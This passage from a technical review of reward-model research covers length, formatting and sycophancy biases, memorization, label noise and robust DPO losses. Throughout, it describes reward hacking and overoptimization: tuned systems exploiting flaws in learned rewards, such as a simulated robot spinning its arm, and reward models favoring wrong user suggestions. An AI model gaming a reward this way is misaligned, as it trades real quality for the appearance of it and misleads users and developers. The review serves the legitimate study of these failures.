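Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given cue, had GPT-4o add it to the losing answer, and continued training on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per cue. The table shows the change in percentage points, with 95% intervals in parentheses:

| Cue | Altered answer preferred | Disagreement with people |
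|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Lists | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The drop in disagreement was statistically significant only for jargon and vagueness.

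In the new pairs, the answer with the added cue always loses, so training teaches the model to penalize the cue. Randomly labeled ties would teach it to ignore the cue. The reward models had already favored lists about as much as people did, so penalizing lists could make the models favor them less than people do.

### Which pairs a reward model memorizes

Another way to find out what a reward model has learned is to compare its predictions for pairs it trained on with its predictions for pairs it has not seen. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured counterfactual memorization, which is the difference

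$$\mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{pair in training data}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(y_w \succ y_l) \mid \text{pair held out}\big]$$

If models give the preferred answer a 90% chance after training on a pair and 40% without training on it, the pair's memorization score is 0.5. A pair that the model would get right anyway scores near zero. The researchers trained a small Llama model on 25 different selections of users from PRISM, then did the same with Community Alignment. Each pair was in the training data 20 times and held out five times.

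Memorization was highest for pairs with a large gap between the users' scores. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation, since a model would benefit more from memorizing difficult exceptions. For PRISM, their training objective included the size of the gap, which may account for part of the result. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where the objective did not include the gap.

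The models also memorized incidental details of how researchers collected each dataset. In PRISM, the strongest influence was which language model had written each answer. In Community Alignment, whether a user had joined in a second wave of recruitment also had an influence.

On unseen pairs, the reward models relied on length and on whether an answer complied with the request. They usually predicted the label correctly when the preferred answer was longer or more complex. When the preferred answer was a refusal or was short, sometimes a single word, they were often right only if they had trained on the pair. These are statistical associations, and the estimate for each pair is rough because it comes from only five held-out runs.

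This does not rule out the idea that cue use comes mainly from close pairs, which raters settle by length, because memorization only measures how a pair affects the prediction for that same pair. If the model learns a little about length from each of thousands of close pairs, it can predict any one of them without having seen it, and none will stand out as memorized. In the linear model, choosing by length on the closest 20% of pairs produced the same length weight as doing so on a random 20%.

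In a slightly more informative experiment, Singhal and colleagues kept about half of each dataset, leaving out the pairs on which the reward model was most confident. If close pairs were the main source of length bias, the correlation with length should have risen. Instead it fell from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT, from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD, so clear pairs must contribute too. However, "close" here means close according to the reward model, not the raters. Researchers could run a better test with PRISM by leaving out the pairs that users scored almost equally, retraining the model and checking whether it relies less on length.

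### How few formatted pairs are enough

Very few biased pairs can create a preference if nothing else in the data contradicts them. In an experiment by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, the researchers started with pairs labeled by GPT-4 and removed every pair in which an answer contained the format under study. They then added a few pairs of answers that were identical except for that format, always with the formatted answer as the winner. The table shows how often the resulting reward model preferred the formatted answer in 200 test pairs:

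| Share of added pairs | Lists | Bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is no more than about 100 pairs.

The linear model helps explain this sensitivity. If a share $t$ of the data consists of added pairs, and no other pair differs in its use of lists, then $\mu_s$ and $\Sigma_{ss}$ both equal $t$. The share cancels, so the fully trained weight on lists is $2/\beta$ however small $t$ is. In practice, though, a very small share takes longer to have its full effect, and training lasted only one pass over the data.

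Most datasets contain many lists. If only one response had a list in 20% of pairs, and lists won half of those, adding the same 0.14% would produce a weight only about 0.7% as large. The experiment is therefore more relevant to rare cues, such as emojis, where a few raters' habits may be the only evidence a model gets. It does not show that 100 careless labels can bias an ordinary preference dataset.

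Removing formatted answers is not a good solution either. When Zhang and colleagues removed every pair with bold text or lists from the original data, they lost 57% of it, and accuracy on RewardBench's harder chat questions dropped from 71.4% to 64.4%.

### When correcting one cue increases another

Tuning can also turn a successful correction into a new problem. Suppose that the starting model's answers vary in length and in how confident they sound, and that both features are normally distributed with variance 1. Since hedging takes words, let their correlation be −0.3. Tuning on a reward with weights $w$ then shifts the average features by $Cw/\beta$, where $C$ is the matrix of variances and covariances. With $\beta = 1$, a weight of 1 on length and 0.5 on confidence, the results are:

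| Reward | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.85 | +0.20 |
| Length weight removed | −0.15 | +0.50 |

The reward for confidence is the same in both rows. In the first row, the reward for length kept confidence lower because longer answers tended to include more hedging.

*Reward Bias Substitution* reports a similar effect in a real model. The researchers tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a recent reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token from its score. As the penalty rose from zero to its maximum, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, while the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-answer factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Tuning without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. However, overconfidence may not explain the fall in accuracy,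 because the penalty may also have discouraged the model from writing useful intermediate steps.

The usual checks would miss a bias that shifted from one cue to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* includes a proof that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can always distinguish such a shift from a successful correction. To tell them apart, a developer has to tune a model with the corrected reward and measure several cues in its answers. None of the 30 published works surveyed in the paper reported enough to rule out a shift.

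### Removing a direction inside the model

A developer can also correct a reward model without retraining it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, used the vector $h$ from which a reward model computes its score. They averaged this vector over wordy correct answers and over concise correct answers to the same math questions. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$ that represents wordiness. They then replaced each vector with

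$$h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

which removes its component in that direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

This lowered the correlation between score and length from 0.611 to 0.067 for an older DeBERTa-based reward model on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark. Average accuracy on that benchmark across five reward models fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

On math questions, several newer reward models sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a wordy correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to discourage a preference for long answers, so a correction for length can go too far. All five models also scored hedged answers too low. Adding a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%, which may help explain why the length penalty made a model sound more confident.

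The method did not work for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model answered correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other problems. This makes sense if the models use the same internal signal for agreeing with the user and being correct, since users are often right.

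### Biased labels, inherited leanings or easier cues?

Only experiments that hold some of these causes fixed can separate them. Zhang and colleagues changed nothing except adding the list pairs, so their results show that labels can create a preference. The RLCD and Skywork results for length suggest that a preference can also arise without labels that favor the cue.

Good evidence shows that reward models inherit biases from the language models they are built on, but most of it concerns values. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model rated versions of "Love" highest and a Llama-based model rated versions of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the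 same preference data. The researchers found the same difference in the language models before any preference training.

The evidence for surface cues is thinner. The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained without any bold text still preferred bold answers 57.5% of the time, but with 200 test pairs that is barely distinguishable from an even split. Fein and colleagues tested two reward models of the same size, trained with the same procedure. The one based on Qwen accepted wrong suggestions 24% of the time, and the one based on Llama 31%. However, the researchers tested each model only on questions it could answer, so the two sets of questions differed.

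Two methods reweight training pairs without changing their labels. Both were tested on RM-Bench, which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones in different styles. In its hard pairs, the incorrect answer is longer or more heavily formatted, so a reward model that relies on style can do worse than guessing.

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) estimated how each training pair affected a Gemma reward model's results on this benchmark, then reweighted the pairs and retrained the model. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights of pairs during training. It simplifies the style of the winning answer and gives the pair less weight if this greatly changes the score difference between the two answers.

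| Method | Easy pairs | Same style | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 91.3% | 74.4% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1% | 78.2% | 50.0% |

The reweighted Gemma model's accuracy fell as much on easy pairs as it rose on hard ones, and did not improve when the styles matched. Reweighting had stopped the model from following style but had not made it better at recognizing correct answers. The same weights worked for smaller and larger Gemma models and partly for a Llama model, so much of the bias depends on the training pairs, and some may depend on the model family.

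DynaCF improved accuracy on pairs with matching styles by almost four points, as would be expected if ordinary training had taught the model style at the expense of quality because style is easier to learn. When Liu and colleagues computed the weights only once, before training, accuracy on hard pairs fell to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training. They argue that reliance on style develops as the model learns, but a reward model's scores before training are mostly arbitrary and could not have identified the right pairs anyway.

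If style does crowd out quality in this way, random label errors could make reward models rely more on style, but this cannot be tested with the linear model.

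## Labels flipped at random

In the linear model, random flips shrink the weights on quality and length by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. A neural network could behave differently, because it also has to learn to recognize quality. Several research groups have flipped labels on purpose and retrained networks, but most measured only accuracy or overall performance, which can fall without any change in the features a model relies on.

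### Robots that learn from comparisons

The most direct test comes from simulated robots, where researchers know exactly which features should matter. *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) used three main tasks: moving the tip of a robot arm to a target (Reacher), bringing food to a person's mouth (Feeding) and scratching an itch. Each simulator has a formula that scores how well the robot did. The researchers used this formula in place of human raters to decide which of two recorded runs was better. They trained a small reward network on these comparisons, then trained a robot to maximize the network's score.

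The network also received distractors, which are inputs that the formula ignores, such as the angles of the robot's joints. They caused problems even when every label was correct. On Reacher, a network trained on 52,326 comparisons ordered 96.6% of the test pairs correctly, but a robot trained with this network succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for a robot trained on the formula itself. The robot trained with the network had learned to spin its arm. Fast movement was slightly correlated with good scores in the recorded runs, and spinning let the robot move far faster than in any of those runs.

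The researchers then simulated four kinds of imperfect rater. One flipped 10% of labels at random, and another followed the Bradley-Terry model, so it erred mostly on close pairs. The third gave less weight to early parts of a run, and the fourth skipped pairs in which both runs were poor. Test accuracy stayed high, but the robots performed much worse.

The most detailed results are for the Bradley-Terry rater, who mislabeled fewer than 3% of the pairs. The table shows how far the situations that the trained robot sought out differed from those in the recorded runs, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when there is no difference:

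| Task | Correct labels | Bradley-Terry labels |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding, with distractors | 4.7 | 13.2 |
| Feeding, without distractors | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Reacher, 7,140 comparisons | 6.8 | 8.9 |
| Reacher, 52,326 comparisons | 7.4 | 6.7 |

On Feeding, the errors had a much larger effect when the network's input included distractors, as one would expect if the errors made the network rely on distractors more. But this evidence is indirect, because Tien and colleagues did not measure how much weight the networks trained on noisy labels gave each distractor. In one of the two Reacher comparisons, the errors had a larger effect without distractors.

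The result still conflicts with the linear model, in which enough Bradley-Terry labels recover the true weights, with zero weight on the distractors. Chance correlations in finite data may be one reason. But then more comparisons should have helped, and with noisy labels they seemed to make the robots worse.

Finite data could still explain the result. Each dataset's comparisons are all the possible pairs of its recorded runs, 120 in one and 324 in the other, so the larger set has seven times as many comparisons but less than three times as many runs. The researchers also chose their training settings on the middle-sized dataset, and those settings may have suited the largest one less well.

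A small change in the weights may also explain a large change in behavior. Giving speed slightly too much weight hardly affects how a network orders ordinary runs, but a robot can exploit the mistake by moving extremely fast. On the recorded Feeding runs, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward than the one learned from correct labels (a distance of 0.136 against 0.165), but it was further away in the situations that the robots sought out (0.164 against 0.130).

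### Length in reward models trained on swapped labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) is the closest equivalent for language models. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data after swapping the winner and loser in 0% to 50% of the 160,800 training pairs, then measured the correlation between score and response length. It was 0.16 with the original labels, 0.22 with 10% or 20% swapped, and 0.29 with 30% swapped.

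If quality and length were unrelated and nothing else affected the score, a correlation of 0.16 would mean that the model gives length 0.16 times as much weight as quality, and a correlation of 0.29 would mean 0.30 times as much. The relative weight on length would have nearly doubled, whereas the linear model predicts no change.

Chance correlations are unlikely to be the reason. With 160,800 pairs and 30% of labels flipped, they would typically change the ratio by less than 0.01 in the linear model, and they could lower it as easily as raise it.

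A better candidate explanation is that random flips slow the learning of quality more than the learning of length. Suppose the network already represents an answer's length but has to learn to measure quality through two layers. The weight on length then grows at a steady rate during training. The quality weight is a product of two numbers, each of which speeds up the other's growth, so it grows exponentially at first. Flipping 30% of the labels reduces the signal for both features to 40% of its original strength, which leaves the length weight 40% as large as it would be with clean labels. If clean labels would have multiplied the quality weight by 20, the flipped labels multiply it by only $20^{0.4} \approx 3.3$, which leaves it 17% as large. The ratio of the length weight to the quality weight therefore rises by a factor of 2.4.

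In this example the increase is temporary, because with enough training both weights approach their final values and the ratio returns to normal. Wu trained for only one pass over the data. Training longer would test the explanation, but many passes could also make the network memorize the flipped labels.

Reliance on length may not have risen at all. Wu computed the correlation between length and score over all 17,104 test answers instead of comparing the two answers to each prompt. Some of the correlation can therefore come from prompts that get both long answers and high scores, which doesn't affect which of the two answers wins.

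Swapping 50% of the labels leaves no information in them, yet the appendix still gives a correlation of 0.15, about the same as for the original labels. A correlation of that size may come from something other than the labels. The rank correlation for the same condition is 0.39 in the main text but 0.16 in the appendix. The higher figure would mean that a model trained on pure noise orders answers largely by length.

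Errors on close pairs also did more damage than the linear model predicts. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score differences, the reward models lost nearly all of their signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest differences left most of it intact. In the linear model, if quality differences are normally distributed, swapping the closest 30% of pairs reduces the quality weight by only 14%, while swapping the clearest 30% reverses its sign. Either the score differences did not reflect how close the answers were in quality, or networks respond to these errors in a way that the linear model does not capture.

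The swaps were meant to represent a problem Wu had found in people. Fifty raters chose between two answers, and 200 times the website then showed them the rejected answer as their choice and asked them to justify it. They didn't notice the switch 91% of the time. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak, but it doesn't make the labels wrong, because the raters chose before the website switched the answers.

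### Accuracy holds while confidence falls

Reward models can keep most of their accuracy even when many training labels are wrong. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four preference datasets. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but they became less confident, and the probabilities they gave to the preferred answer moved toward 50%.

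This is roughly what we would expect if all the weights shrink together, since that reduces the difference between two scores without changing which is higher. Shrinking the weights can even improve calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. A model can be well calibrated without being accurate, since one that always answered 50% would have no mismatch. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels reduced the average mismatch from 0.183 to 0.086. The model had been overconfident, and the flips made it less so without making it more accurate.

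The accuracy figures are less reassuring than they look, because random guessing would match half the labels. The 79% comes from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Anthropic's data. If that model had matched 65% of labels before the flips, it would have matched only 51% afterward.

The original labels already contained errors, so "zero noise" in this study and in Wu's means no added noise. If 20% of the labels were already wrong at random, flipping a random 30% of all labels would raise the error rate to 38%.

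Shen and colleagues did not measure how much their models relied on cues such as length. Accuracy on ordinary pairs does not measure this either, because a model that had started to rely more on length would still do well wherever longer answers tend to win. They also tested their models on RewardBench, whose harder chat questions might have exposed such a change, but most of the models did too poorly on these questions for a comparison to be useful.

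The tuned language model can be much more sensitive to flipped labels than the reward model's accuracy suggests. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) used a large reward model to supply the correct labels, so the comparison without noise had no errors. They then added errors, tuned a 770-million-parameter model with DPO, and measured how often the large reward model preferred its answers to those of the starting model. Below an error rate of 30%, a ten-point increase in the error rate lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points.

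Uniform shrinkage explains much of this pattern. Suppose that clean labels improve the average answer by three standard deviations, and that this gain stays proportional to the signal left after flips. The win rate would then be 98% without errors, 80% with 30% of labels wrong, 66% with 40% wrong and 50% with half wrong. It falls slowly at first because the tuned model starts so far ahead.

The measured drop at high error rates is steeper than in this example, and with completely random labels the tuned model did worse than the starting model. Uniform shrinkage alone would have left the starting model unchanged, so the tuned model must have learned something harmful from the random labels by chance, as happens in the linear model when data are limited.

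Gao and colleagues compared random flips, Bradley-Terry errors and errors from adding random noise to each answer's score. They conclude that the rate of errors matters but the type does not. None of these errors depends on a visible feature of the answer, so the conclusion doesn't extend to raters who judge answers by their length.

Increasing $\beta$, the penalty for moving away from the starting model, generally did not help and sometimes made results worse. In the linear model, flips already have the same effect as a stronger penalty. Filtering out pairs by confidence helped with some types of error.

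### Simulated raters who make mistakes

Some researchers flip labels at random to make simulated raters resemble people. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses language models as a cheap substitute for human feedback. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with human raters 65% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other (66%). But its labels did not reproduce the overoptimization that occurs with human labels, in which further tuning keeps raising the reward model's score while the answers get worse.

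The researchers therefore used 13 simulated raters, with different models and prompts, and flipped 25% of their choices at random. Overoptimization then appeared. The main comparison cannot show which change was responsible because they made both at once, but in a separate test overoptimization also seemed to occur with the random flips alone.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, made a cleaner comparison. They trained smaller reward models on labels from a 7-billion-parameter reward model, with either none or 25% of the labels flipped. They then used the smaller models to choose the best of up to 12,500 answers to each prompt, and scored the chosen answers with the large model.

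The researchers also tried ensembles of five reward models, which differed only in their random starting values and the order of the training data. One version averaged the five scores, and another used the lowest. A third subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

$$R = \bar{R} - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, \dots, R_5)$$

Ensembles improved the final result over a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with flipped ones. Averaging prevented overoptimization when the labels were clean, but not when a quarter of them were flipped. The other two ensemble methods prevented it in both cases.

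The five models also disagreed much more when the labels were noisy. Random flips had made their scores depend more on chance differences between training runs, which an ensemble can average out. But all five were trained on the same flipped labels, so they could also share some mistakes, which may be why averaging was not enough.

An ensemble of reward models cannot correct a preference for length that all its members learned from the labels, just as a majority vote cannot correct a bias that the raters share. Developers can also average the weights of several reward models, which leaves only one model to run. For linear models, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the scores, so it has the same limitation.

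A third comparison points to limited data. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compared clean labels with labels containing 25% noise, using 10,000 to 80,000 training examples. Reward hacking, the paper's term for overoptimization, was more pronounced with noise and with less data, which is the pattern chance errors would produce.

All three studies include a comparison without added noise, and in all three, noise made the reward model easier to exploit. None of them identifies the feature that was exploited. The tuned models may have produced longer answers, or they may have exploited errors specific to one reward model. The researchers could easily check this by measuring the length and formatting of the answers that the clean and noisy reward models picked.

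### When noise weakened a shortcut

Random errors can also make a network rely less on an easy feature. Vashisht, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Label Noise on Learning Complex Features*, trained small image classifiers in two stages, first with 10% of the labels flipped and then with the correct labels. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, shows land birds and water birds against backgrounds of land or water. In training, the background matched the bird either always or 95% of the time. The table shows accuracy on test images with matching and mismatched backgrounds:

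| Background in training | Labels in training | Matching | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always matches | Correct only | 85.2% | 38.5% |
| Always matches | Flipped first, then correct | 78.1% | 44.1% |
| Matches 95% of the time | Correct only | 84.1% | 44.4% |
| Matches 95% of the time | Flipped first, then correct | 77.8% | 46.9% |

The networks had not become better at recognizing birds. Half of the test images had matching backgrounds, so overall accuracy did not improve. It went from 61.9% to 61.1% in the first two rows.

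The networks did rely less on the background. Its effect on accuracy, measured as half the gap between the two columns, fell from 23.4 to 17.0 points. The bird's contribution, measured as overall accuracy minus 50%, fell only from 11.9 to 11.1 points. The shift away from the background was smaller when the background was a less reliable guide, with its influence falling by 22% and the bird's by 13%.

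Another test had the opposite result. Each image had a handwritten digit at the top and a piece of clothing at the bottom, and the digit was much easier to learn. When the digit predicted the label only 95% of the time, networks trained on correct labels mostly used the clothing, and still got 93.1% right after the researchers shuffled the digits. Networks first trained on flipped labels got only 81.2% right, so they relied on the digit more.

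This second test may be the better guide to preference data, where cues such as length are far from perfect. But the Waterbirds result with an imperfect cue was the opposite, so the two tests do not support a general rule.

Neither result carries over directly to preference training, because the labels were flipped only in the first stage. Vashisht and colleagues suggest that the network needs a complicated decision rule to fit the flipped labels and then keeps it after the labels are corrected. Reward models often see each pair only once, so they have little chance to memorize individual errors, and nobody corrects the labels afterward. The closest practical equivalent would be to train first on cheap, noisy labels and then on careful ones. Even then, a developer would need to rule out an effect from the extra stage itself, since the researchers compared their method with ordinary training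 instead of with two stages of training on correct labels.

### The missing experiment

Vashisht and colleagues varied both the noise and the strength of the cue, but only in images and with two levels of each. No test from 2025 or 2026 appears to vary both with preference labels for a language model and then measure reliance on the cue.

The hotel task from Moya and colleagues would be a good place to start, because researchers can set how closely its spurious details follow quality. They could train a small model under twelve conditions, combining flip rates of 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% with three strengths of that correlation. Ties would again show how much each model relies on the spurious details, if researchers divide the score difference in each tie by the difference that a fixed improvement in quality produces. Without that division, the general loss of confidence caused by flipped labels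 would look like less reliance on the spurious details.

If flips shrink everything equally, this ratio will stay the same at every flip rate. If flips raise the ratio through chance correlations, the increase should get smaller with more pairs, even when the number of training updates stays the same. If they raise it by slowing the learning of quality, the increase should get smaller with more updates on fresh pairs from the same source.

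## Losses built to tolerate wrong labels

Several research groups have designed robust losses, which are training objectives meant to limit the harm from wrong labels without re-rating the pairs. Most assume that errors are random. Randomly flipped labels shrink all of a model's weights, but labels based on length add weight on length, so these losses may behave quite differently when raters judge by length.

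### Smoothing a label or correcting it

Write $z = \beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]$ for the score difference in favor of the labeled winner, so that DPO's loss on a pair is $\ell(z) = -\log\sigma(z)$. Label smoothing treats each label as only probably right. With an assumed error rate $\varepsilon$, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)$$

Eric Mitchell proposed this version of DPO in 2023 and called it conservative DPO. The loss is lowest when the model gives the labeled winner a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, so training on any single label doesn't push that probability all the way to 1.

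Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, point out that smoothing does not undo the errors. Averaged over random flips, the smoothed loss still differs from the loss that correct labels would give. Their robust DPO subtracts the second term instead of adding it, and rescales the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(z) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

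If a pair's label has a 20% chance of being wrong and the model favors the better answer by one point, the model gives that answer a 73% probability of being preferred. DPO's loss is 0.313 with a correct label and 1.313 with a wrong one. The robust loss is $(0.8 \times 0.313 - 0.2 \times 1.313)/0.6 = -0.020$ if the label is right and 1.647 if it is wrong. Its average is $0.8 \times (-0.020) + 0.2 \times 1.647 = 0.313$, the same as DPO's loss with a correct label.

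Because $\ell(-z) = \ell(z) + z$, smoothing simply adds $\varepsilon z$ to DPO's loss, and the robust loss subtracts $\varepsilon z/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the score difference toward the labeled winner in this example, and the probability of the better answer at which the pushes would balance if the pair had many labels:

| Loss | Push, label right | Push, label wrong | Average push toward better answer | Balances at |
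|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO without errors | 0.27 | | 0.27 | never |
| DPO | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 80% |
| Smoothed | 0.07 | 0.53 | −0.05 | 68% |
| Robust | 0.60 | 1.06 | 0.27 | never |

Noisy labels already make the model less confident, and smoothing lowers its confidence further. The robust loss is correct on average because it gives every label a larger gradient weight, including the wrong ones. Most datasets have only one label per pair, so only other, similar pairs can offset a wrong label. The gradient weight also never falls below 0.33, however well the model fits the label. A network that can memorize individual pairs would therefore keep moving further in the wrong direction on mislabeled ones. Chowdhury and colleagues' guarantee assumes a limit on the size of the model's parameters.

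### Both losses keep the ratio of length to quality

In the linear approximation, smoothing multiplies $\mu$ by $1-2\varepsilon$ and the robust loss divides it by the same number. Neither changes $\Sigma$. All the weights therefore grow or shrink together, as these cases from the earlier worked example show, with $\varepsilon$ set to the true share of wrong labels:

| Labels | $\varepsilon$ | DPO (quality, length) | Smoothed | Robust | Ratio |
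|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% flipped at random | 0.2 | (0.48, 0) | (0.29, 0) | (0.80, 0) | 0 |
| 20% go to the longer answer | 0.1 | (0.64, 0.16) | (0.51, 0.13) | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.25 |

When label errors are random, the robust loss restores the weights that correct labels would have produced. When the errors depend on response length, it amplifies the raters' shared bias along with the signal, so the length weight ends up higher than with ordinary DPO.

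In this approximation, both methods are equivalent to changing $\beta$. Robust DPO with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ is equivalent to lowering $\beta$ by 40%, and a wrong guess for $\varepsilon$ only changes the overall scale. *ROPO* (2024), which proposes a competing method, argues that robust DPO tolerates noise only if $\varepsilon$ exactly equals the true error rate, and conservative DPO only if $\varepsilon = 0.5$. But at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, conservative DPO's smoothed loss is lowest when the two answers in every pair get equal scores, so the model learns nothing about which answer is better.

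The correction doesn't remove chance errors either. Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO needs roughly $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs as DPO with clean labels, which is 2.8 times as many at a 20% error rate and 25 times at 40%. In the worked example, with 1,000 pairs and 40% of labels flipped, the ratio of length to quality that typically arises by chance is 0.20 both before and after the correction.

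A correction with two error rates could remove the length bias. In the table's second row, raters never err when the longer answer is better, but they choose wrongly in 20% of pairs when the shorter one is better. Write $\ell_{\text{long}}$ and $\ell_{\text{short}}$ for DPO's loss when the label names the longer or the shorter answer as the winner. The developer can keep $\ell_{\text{long}}$ for pairs that the longer answer won and use

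$$\frac{\ell_{\text{short}} - 0.2\,\ell_{\text{long}}}{0.8}$$

for pairs that the shorter one won. The average loss then equals the loss with correct labels, and the weights return to (0.80, 0). A vote for the shorter answer counts for more, much as it does with the per-rater bias parameters of BA-DPO. To learn the two rates, the developer would need pairs with known answers, including enough in which the shorter answer is better.

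### Tests with random and length-directed errors

Chowdhury and colleagues tuned GPT-2 to continue movie reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward. They trained on 10,000 pairs and flipped 40% of the labels at random. After 1,000 updates, the average reward was 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with smoothing and 0.99 with the robust loss, which matched DPO trained on clean labels. Smoothing did help when they instead trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning: the average reward was 0.78 with the ordinary loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the robust loss.

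On Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, they tried assumed error rates from 10% to 40%, and test accuracy was highest at 10%. With Llama-2-7B, ordinary DPO improved the GPT-4-judged win rate over the starting model by 45.8%, smoothing improved it by 39.2%, and the robust loss improved it by 51.2%. These experiments measured reward, accuracy and win rate, but not length. A comparison with ordinary DPO at a lower $\beta$ would show whether the correction does more than strengthen training.

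Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, came closer to testing what happens when errors follow length. They tuned Llama-2-7B on pairs from UltraFeedback. For 30% or 50% of the pairs, they picked those with the largest differences in length and labeled the longer answer as the winner. The table gives results on 150 prompts, with GPT-4 comparing each model's answers to those of the starting model:

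| Method | Tokens, 30% biased | Win rate, 30% biased | Tokens, 50% biased | Win rate, 50% biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 407 | 36.2% | 418 | 35.5% |
| Conservative DPO | 366 | 33.5% | 361 | 29.4% |
| Robust DPO | 450 | 57.0% | 472 | 58.3% |

As the linear model predicts, the robust loss produced the longest answers and smoothing produced the shortest. The robust loss also had the highest win rate. Its answers may have been better, or GPT-4 may have favored them for their length, and win rates alone cannot show which.

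The support is limited, though. In a second experiment, with both harmful and length-biased labels, conservative DPO's answers were slightly longer than DPO's (389 tokens against 380), and robust DPO's were again the longest, at 396. The paper's appendix also swaps the two weights in conservative DPO. If the code had the same mistake, conservative DPO was training against its labels, and its short answers in the first experiment would need a different explanation. Finally, the longer answer was better in some of the selected pairs, so fewer than 30% or 50% of the labels were wrong.

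### Finding suspect pairs with ten reward models

A developer can look for the wrong labels instead of changing the loss for every pair. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, each with the pairs in a different order. They defined a pair's preference strength as the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's, averaged over the ten models. It was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, so on average the models scored the rejected response higher in those pairs, despite having trained on the labels.

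The researchers then had GPT-4 judge the validation pairs. It agreed with 16.4% of the labels for the 500 pairs with the lowest preference strength, 54.4% for pairs with strength near zero, and 95.6% for the 500 pairs with the highest strength.

The researchers also trained a new reward model on each tenth of the training data. Models trained on the weakest 20% of pairs did worse than guessing on the validation set, and those trained on the next 20% did about as well as guessing. Flipping the labels of the weakest 20% led to much better models. In full training runs, the ordinary reward model's accuracy peaked at around 4,500 updates and then fell, but accuracy stayed stable when the researchers flipped or smoothed the suspect labels.

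Worse-than-chance accuracy doesn't prove that the weakest labels are wrong. By definition, these pairs contradict what the ten models learned, and the validation labels largely follow the same patterns as the training labels. If the models had learned to score long answers higher, a correct label favoring a short answer could be among the weakest. GPT-4's judgments are better evidence, but GPT-4 may also be biased toward long answers.

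The published examples do not settle this. In a pair with a strength of −5.86, the labeled winner answers a question about how to study with only "That's a tough one." and the loser gives a paragraph of advice, so the label is almost certainly wrong. But in a pair with a strength of 9.16, a short refusal to give out a singer's home address beats a longer reply that complies, so the models were not simply favoring longer replies.

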